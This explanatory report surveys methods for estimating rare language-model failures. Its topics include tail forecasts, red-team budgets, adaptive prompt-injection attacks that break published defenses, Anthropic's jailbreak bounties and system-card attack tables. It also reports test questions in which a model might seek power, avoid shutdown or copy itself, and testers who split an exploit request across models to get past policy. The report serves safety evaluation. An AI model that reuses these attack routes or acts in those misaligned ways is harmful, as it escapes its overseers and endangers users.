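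Aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure across the deployment, depends on ordinary prompts as well as the worst ones. Jones and colleagues forecast it by simulating the deployment, drawing a random elicitation probability for each prompt. They used the measured values for the common range and the extended line for prompts too rare for the test to contain. With 1,000 test prompts and deployments of 10,000 to 500,000 prompts, the average error was 1.3, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

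### Misaligned actions and red-teaming budgets

A second set of experiments looked at bad behavior that an unlucky choice of system prompt might cause, without any attacker. A system prompt is a standing instruction that developers often give a language model, such as "you are an assistant for a sales team". Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts covering 21 fields of work and 15 tones. They then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one of two answers was misaligned, meaning that the model would seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Here p is the probability that the model picks that answer.

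The Gumbel-tail forecasts of the worst system prompt were off by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Errors were larger where forecasting is mainly useful, when no system prompt in the test makes the misaligned answer the more likely one: 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the baseline. For scores that combined ten questions, the baseline's error was slightly lower (0.06 against 0.07), though not on the logarithmic scale. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to artificial questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

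A red team with a fixed budget can have a cheap model write many prompts or an expensive model write fewer, better ones. The researchers also used their forecasts to choose between these options by predicting the worst prompt from each source. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the cheap model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the expensive one, with Sonnet's price assumed to be 10 to 100 times higher. The forecasts identified the better source in 63% of 223 settings, while always picking the more frequent winner would have been right in 54%. When the true difference between the sources was more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

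The further the forecasts extrapolated, the more they tended to overestimate. The cheap model always writes more prompts, so its forecast extends further, which probably biases the choice toward it.

### What the forecasts leave out

The probability that a model produces one exact sentence is a poor measure of the probability that it produces a harmful answer. It leaves out answers that give the same information in a different order, which are just as dangerous. So even a perfect forecast of the sentence's probability under the worst prompt could be far below the worst-case probability of a harmful answer.

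Jones and colleagues tested this in a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 outputs per prompt and counting those that contained the key word. The highest scores mostly fell near a straight line, though not for every substance. Forecasts made from 100 to 1,000 prompts for deployments of up to 10,000 had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for simply using the highest probability in the test. When the worst test prompt was below 0.5 and the worst deployment prompt was above it, the forecast exceeded 0.5 in 75% of cases. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the forecast would raise a false alarm.

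The key word is still a proxy, since a refusal that mentions it also counts. The true maxima in this experiment came from the same kind of noisy sampling as the test, so both tend to be too high, and comparing them could not reveal this error.

Sampling also increases the number of queries needed. At 100 outputs each, 1,000 prompts take 100,000 queries. To reduce this number, Jones and colleagues suggest using importance sampling or stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to reach the top ten. Angell and colleagues present their importance sampling estimates as a remedy for the reliance on fixed sentences, and Parulekar and Liu suggest that their probability estimates could serve as inputs to the forecasts, but better inputs would not make the trend that the forecasts extrapolate any more linear.

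The deployment sets in these experiments were at most about 1,000 times larger than the test sets, because checking a forecast for a billion prompts would mean measuring all of them. Jones and colleagues reply that a real deployment would require only slightly more extrapolation on their logarithmic plot. The example partly supports this. For a billion prompts, the forecast probability is 0.29, and changing the line's slope by a third in either direction gives 0.09 or 0.53. The relative range is no wider than for 100,000 prompts, because probabilities cannot exceed 1.

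But this calculation assumes that the line stays straight for six more powers of ten beyond the test. An auditor with 1,000 prompts can fit the line to 100 of them and check whether it predicts the worst of the other 900. This would reveal a bend within the data but not one beyond it.

Jones and colleagues list other gaps as future work. Their method gives a single number with no margin of error, and it does not check whether another limit law would fit better. It also requires representative prompts, which they hope past usage or a small beta test can supply. They suggest updating the forecast during deployment with new, real prompts. That would show a developer how close the model is to failing before it fails, but only if dangerous prompts become more dangerous gradually.

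*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that reaches rare failures in stages instead of extrapolating. It generates random prompts, keeps those with the most severe responses, varies them, and repeats, while tracking how rare each stage is. The method estimated the probability of extremely long replies with as few as 200 evaluations, and it worked on commercial models using only their inputs and outputs. However, the prompts are strings of tokens chosen by a mathematical formula. Eshra and colleagues found that the probabilities changed substantially with the source of the prompts, and they warn against reading these probabilities as rates in real use.

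### Forecasts on public models

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecasts on English prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. They measured the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They did not repeat the experiment on dangerous substances because it would have required releasing potentially harmful material.

The experiment covered 11 open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, using 44 test prompts and a range of deployment sizes for each. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true maximum was 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

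These figures make the method look worse than it would in normal use, because 44 prompts is less than half of the smallest test set Jones and colleagues used, and the deployment sizes are the least favorable ones. But the errors here are underestimates, which are more dangerous than the overestimates Jones and colleagues mostly saw.

Larger tests did not remove the forecast error. Using one of the smaller models and a similar offensive-word score, Schwarzer and Niekum varied the number of test prompts while keeping the deployment ten times the size of the test. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. A safety margin calculated at one test size could therefore shift the forecast in the wrong direction at another.

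The analysis splits the forecast error into parts. One is the random error from using ten scores, which varies between models only with the scale of the tail. Another comes from curvature in the tail and can make the forecast too high or too low. A third comes from the mixture problem, where the test misses a rare kind of dangerous prompt, and this error always makes the forecast too low. If the scores of common prompts are little help in predicting the scores of rare ones, a better formula cannot fix the forecast.

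### Training a model to be easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore proposed changing the model instead of the formula. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, and used the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set. They then adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error.

A model could satisfy this objective by becoming more dangerous, because when the forecast is too low, raising the scores of the test prompts makes the forecast more accurate. In an early run without protection against this, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of failure on new prompts rose from 0.11 to more than 0.5. The final method therefore blocks any adjustment aimed at raising a prompt's risk.

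In the main language experiment, the model played a game in which it had to keep a password secret. About one prompt in 300 was a specially optimized attack, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords not used in training, the method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Simply training the model to leak less reduced the error by a factor of less than six, as did correcting the forecasts afterward. The method also made the worst prompt far less likely to succeed.

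The advantage was less clear in a second experiment, where a simulated agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. The method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for better performance (15). Adding a correction to the forecasts in both cases raised the factors to 52 for the method and 26 for ordinary training.

The first attempt on real prompts improved the forecasts at all four model sizes. But Schwarzer and Niekum checked the replies of three of the trained models and found that they no longer gave usable answers to ordinary questions and mostly produced asterisks. They do not count those runs as evidence for the method. A version designed to change the model as little as possible kept the replies normal, reduced the total squared error by a factor of 3.2, and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

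The approach is mainly useful to developers, who can change the model and have the compute to score large sets of prompts during training. Schwarzer and Niekum tested it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters. They also tested it only on new prompts of the kinds used in training, so it may not help with kinds of attack the developer didn't anticipate. Auditors of such a model also need to consider that the developer trained it on the same measurement used to make the forecast.

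Schwarzer and Niekum recommend checking the trained model with measurements that the training did not use. Their password score covered only the first token of a reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later instead. In a test of 8,064 longer replies, the original 4-billion-parameter model leaked the password 388 times, 170 of them only after the first token. The trained version did not leak it.

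## Does deliberate search find the worst case sooner than sampling?

The forecasts in the last section start from random prompts, but red teams rarely choose prompts at random. An expert who gets a refusal guesses what caused it and rewords the request. An optimizer is a program that tries many small changes to a prompt and keeps the ones that raise a score.

An optimizer guided by a judge's score can need far fewer queries than random sampling. For example, a prompt might have ten slots, each holding one of ten phrases, with only one of the 10 billion combinations making the model fail. Random sampling would take about 7 billion queries for an even chance of finding it. If the score rises with every correct phrase, an optimizer can settle one slot at a time and finish within 100 queries. But if the score stays at zero until all ten phrases are right, the optimizer does hardly better than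 random sampling. Srivastava's bound for adaptive auditors describes a similar situation.

### What the results of a search prove

The worst failure a search finds is a lower limit on the worst case, just as it would be if sampling had found it. The rest of the search record is hard to interpret. The rule of three, the binomial intervals and the tail fits don't apply, because most queries in a search are variations on earlier ones. The share of queries that produce failures depends on the searcher's skill as much as on the model.

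An auditor can get a valid confidence interval for one prompt's elicitation probability by querying that prompt again after the search ends. If 30 of 100 new outputs from the highest-scoring prompt are failures, the exact 95% binomial interval is 21% to 40%, so the worst-prompt risk is very probably at least 21%. The outputs have to be new because the search picked this prompt for its high score, which may partly reflect luck or judge error.

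No such fix exists for the maximum, because an optimizer can get stuck on a lower peak. For example, an attack might have a single setting, from 0 to 100, and two peaks in severity. The broad peak covers settings 0 to 98 and reaches 0.3. The narrow one covers 98 to 100, rising linearly to 0.9 at setting 99 and then falling again. The optimizer starts at a random setting and moves uphill until every small step lowers the severity.

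An auditor who runs the search ten times, with 100 queries per run, has an 82% chance of getting 0.3 every time, even though the true maximum is three times as high. If the auditor treated the 1,000 queries as independent draws, the formula for sample maxima would give an upper limit of 0.3% on the share of settings that score above 0.3, but the true share is 1.3%. Only the ten starting points are independent. From those, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 26% of starting points lead to a higher peak, which is correct but not very useful. In this example, querying 1,000 random settings would have worked better, since about 13 of them would have scored above 0.3.

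### Defenses that only stopped the search

Many published defenses for image classifiers worked by getting the attacker's search stuck. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner) examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. Their developers had argued, without a formal proof, that each would withstand an attacker with white-box access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking (the effect that Goodfellow used against CLEVER). Some contained a step with no useful gradient, some added randomness, and some ran such a long chain of computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. With attacks adapted to each defense, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

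One of the defenses, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. A classifier with this encoding still labeled 50% of the pictures correctly under its developers' own attack, but none under the attack by Athalye and colleagues, which had the same limit on distortion. An early version of their paper, which covered eight defenses, also lists one without obfuscated gradients. That defense trains the network on adversarial examples, and the network kept 47% accuracy.

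Athalye and colleagues list four signs that a search has got stuck:

- An attack that takes a single step does better than one that takes many.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on distortion still fails on some pictures, although it could replace them with anything.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.

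The developers of thermometer encoding reported results that showed the second sign. A version with extra training had 80% accuracy, but adversarial examples made for a different network reduced it to 67%. The two-peak example would show the fourth sign. Every gradient-masking defense that Athalye and colleagues knew of showed at least one of these signs, but they caution that the list may not cover all cases, so a search that shows none of them may still be stuck.

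### Retests of language model defenses

Similar results have since appeared for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) retested two defenses that work by changing the prompt. One marks the trusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The fixed attacks in a public benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses. People also broke both, with 265 successful attacks on the first and 178 on the second.

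The full retest covered twelve published defenses and reached attack success rates above 90%, according to the summary in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026). The paper also describes a retest by Zhan and colleagues (2025), in which adaptive attacks on eight defenses succeeded more than half the time. It argues that a detector that does 10% better on a fixed benchmark is typically no harder for an adaptive attacker to evade.

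*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) points to a simple cause: several developers had tried only a few existing attacks and had not adapted any to their own defense. An attacker needs only one attack that works, so a defense should be judged by the success rate of the best attack. A low average over weak attacks is weak evidence that the defense is secure. However, the retests don't show what share of all defenses would fail, because the researchers chose which ones to attack.

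Adaptive search with a small budget can achieve much less. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), a ready-made attack broke 2 of 80 scenarios, and an adaptive optimizer with 25 queries to the defending model broke 6. With so few scenarios, a difference of four could be due to chance. A prepared collection of attack strategies also helped a weaker attacking model more than a stronger one, so some of a search's success comes from the attacker's prior knowledge.

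### Thousands of hours of expert attacks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is a single method that works on every question in a forbidden set. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports two large searches for a universal jailbreak against classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs. In the first, invited participants attacked a prototype, which held up but refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run. Anthropic then revised the system and opened a public demonstration in February 2025, with questions about chemical weapons.

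| | Prototype | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Duration | two months | one week |
| Estimated effort | more than 3,000 hours | about 3,700 hours |
| Questions to answer | 10 | 8 |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | none | one, and one borderline case |

(The 339 participants equal the number who passed the first question, so the count probably leaves out people who tried and failed.)

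If universal jailbreaks were found at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, a 3,000-hour search would find none about 44% of the time. Finding none in the prototype is therefore weak evidence that it was stronger than the system in the demonstration.

The rate was probably not steady either. In the public test, which included more than 300,000 chats, nobody got all eight questions answered in the first five days, so a five-day test would have recorded no complete success. Four participants succeeded in the last two days. By then they had had time to learn from earlier attempts, and the prizes Anthropic announced on the third day may have drawn more effort.

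Anthropic notes that attackers had an easier task in the demonstration than they would in practice. They got immediate feedback from an automated grader on whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week instead of repairing weak points as they appeared. So the result shows that a universal jailbreak existed for that system, but it doesn't reliably indicate how long a real attacker would take to find one.

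In automated tests, Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, of which 86% worked on the unguarded model and 4.4% on the revised system. These success rates describe one collection of prompts and can't measure whether a single method would get answers to all eight questions.

### How success grows with attempts

Some system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety tests that developers publish when they release a model, now give attack success by number of attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, does so for a prompt injection benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The table adds two older models, with figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and from VentureBeat's report on the Opus 4.6 card. The older figures come from other tests, so for those two models only the growth in attack success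 with more attempts is informative.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 | 15 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | – | – |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | – | – |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | – | – |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | – | 63% | – |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | – | – | – | 78.6% |

The success rate grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts while it is low, then more slowly as it rises. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had a 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time, rather than the observed 63%. Some scenarios are evidently much harder to attack than others, as with the harmful requests in the ASR@N forecasts. The type of task matters too, since all 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed.

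The figures for Fable 5.1 rest on only five successes in 7,124 runs. The attacks came from a fixed set of 1,804 that people had submitted in competitions against other models. Anthropic leaves out models that those competitions targeted, because attacks tailored to a model tend to work better on it. The top row therefore shows how Fable 5.1 handles attacks written for other models, and drawing fifteen attempts from a fixed list is closer to sampling than to search. Anthropic warns that such lists can give a false sense of security.

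For this reason the card also reports results from Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test. Shade makes 200 attempts at each scenario. Gray Swan then built a stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same scenarios. The table gives the results for models that reason before answering, without Anthropic's extra filters against prompt injection.

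| Model | Weaker attacker: successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Stronger attacker: successful attempts | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |

Opus 5 went from second best against the weaker attacker to worst against the stronger one. For Sonnet 5, the weaker attacker's 8,000 attempts would give a binomial interval of about 0.2% to 0.45%, and the stronger attacker's success rate was more than 40 times the upper end. More attempts by the weaker attacker would have measured its own success rate more precisely without revealing how often the stronger attacker could succeed.

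The extra filters lowered the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 to 18.21% of attempts, but the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios at least once. A developer who reported only the success rate would show a large improvement, even though the number of scenarios broken had not fallen.

Fable 5.1's result partly reflects the behavior of the older Opus 4.8, because a cybersecurity classifier passed about 64% of requests to that model. All the successful attacks came from those requests, and none came from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The rule of three's upper limit of about 0.1% doesn't apply here because Gray Swan trains its attacker, Shade, against earlier Claude models and runs it unchanged on new ones, so Shade had not searched for weaknesses specific to Fable 5.1.

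The card gives no success rates for Shade at intermediate numbers of attempts, so readers cannot see how quickly the attacks succeeded. Anthropic also describes the setup as deliberately generous to the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are targeting and risk detection if they keep trying, so the 90.93% figure does not predict how often attacks would succeed in ordinary use.

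Anthropic has since released newer models, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the Fable 5.1 card lists Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash as the best model from another developer, at 9.2% after 15 attempts. Other developers' models may have run with different safeguards, so the comparison is approximate.

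OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and internal and external attacks. This ranking doesn't show how fast either model's failures accumulate with repeated attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

Expert testing can also expose failures that a count of bad outputs would miss. Before the release of Fable 5.1, the firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to obtain working exploits for known software flaws. It never got one from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions the testers reached an exploit by splitting the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows and having a weaker model supply the missing parts. A judge that looked at Fable 5.1's outputs one by one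 could have passed them all. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable 5.1's help.

### Dividing a budget when only the maximum counts

A red team with several attack methods has to decide how many queries to use on each. Mathematicians call this the multi-armed bandit problem, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. In the usual version, the gambler wants the largest total payout and so looks for the machine, or arm, with the highest average. In the extreme bandit problem, also called the max K-armed bandit problem, only the largest single payout counts.

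*Extreme bandits* measures a strategy by its extreme regret,

$$\mathbb{E}[R_n]=\max_{k\le K}\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{t\le n}X_{k,t}\Big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{t\le n}X_{I_t,t}\Big].$$

Here $X_{k,t}$ is the reward arm k would give at time t, and $I_t$ is the arm the strategy chooses. The first term is the expected maximum from using all n queries on the best arm, and the second is what the strategy achieves.

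Over a long enough run, the best method is the one with the heaviest tail, even if its average is low. For example, suppose the severities from method A follow an exponential distribution with mean 5, and those from method B follow a power law with mean 1.5 and α = 1.5. The table shows the median of the highest severity found.

| Queries | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 3 |
| 100 | 25 | 14 |
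| 1,000 | 36 | 64 |
| 10,000 | 48 | 296 |

An auditor with 100 queries should use A, and one with 1,000 should use B, but this is hard to find out. An auditor who tries each method 100 times and then commits to the one with the higher maximum will choose B only about a quarter of the time.

*Max K-armed bandit* (2017) turns this into the ordinary problem. The auditor counts every payout below a high threshold as zero, then looks for the arm with the highest average. The paper proves that for tails close to a power law, and a high enough threshold, that arm is also the best one for finding the maximum. The same thing happens in the example. With a threshold of 10, A still has the higher average (2.0 against 0.3), but with a threshold of 30, B does (0.19 against 0.09). However, either method passes 30 only about once in 400 to 500 queries, so a small budget yields almost no nonzero payouts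 to average.

In the main results, a good strategy eventually does about as well as one that knows the best arm from the start. *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits* (2022) summarizes these results for Max-Median, an algorithm that doesn't assume a particular type of distribution. For tails that fall off exponentially, its regret shrinks to zero as the budget grows. For power-law tails, the guarantee is only that the regret becomes small relative to the maximum.

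These statements are about unlimited budgets and give no number for 1,000 queries. They also depend on conditions that a red team may not meet. *Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics* (2021) assumes independent payouts and one arm that dominates in the long run, but a human attacker's method changes with practice.

When an auditor cannot yet tell the tails apart, an even split is a reasonable default. In the example, 500 queries on each method give a typical maximum of about 44, compared with 64 if the whole budget goes to B and 36 if it all goes to A. An even split always does at least as well as using half the budget on the better method alone. Forecasts can help an auditor choose, but those by Jones and colleagues picked the better of two prompt-writing models only 63% of the time.

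### Failures that nobody meets by chance

A failure found by search can be rare in ordinary use. If users filled the ten-slot prompt at random 2.5 billion times a day, the failing combination would come up about once every four days. With twenty slots, it would come up about once in 110 million years, but an optimizer with partial credit could still find it within 200 queries.

Sampling from realistic use is better suited than deliberate search to measuring aggregate risk. An optimizer discards prompts with a small chance of causing failure as soon as it finds one more likely to cause failure, so its results are of little use for estimating the total risk from those prompts.

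A rare failure, like the bad prompt in System B, can still become common once an attacker reuses it. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends a malicious email to a thousand inboxes. If the email works, it compromises every agent that summarizes it. The likelihood of reuse depends on who else is searching for failures and what they would gain, and an auditor cannot measure either by querying the model.
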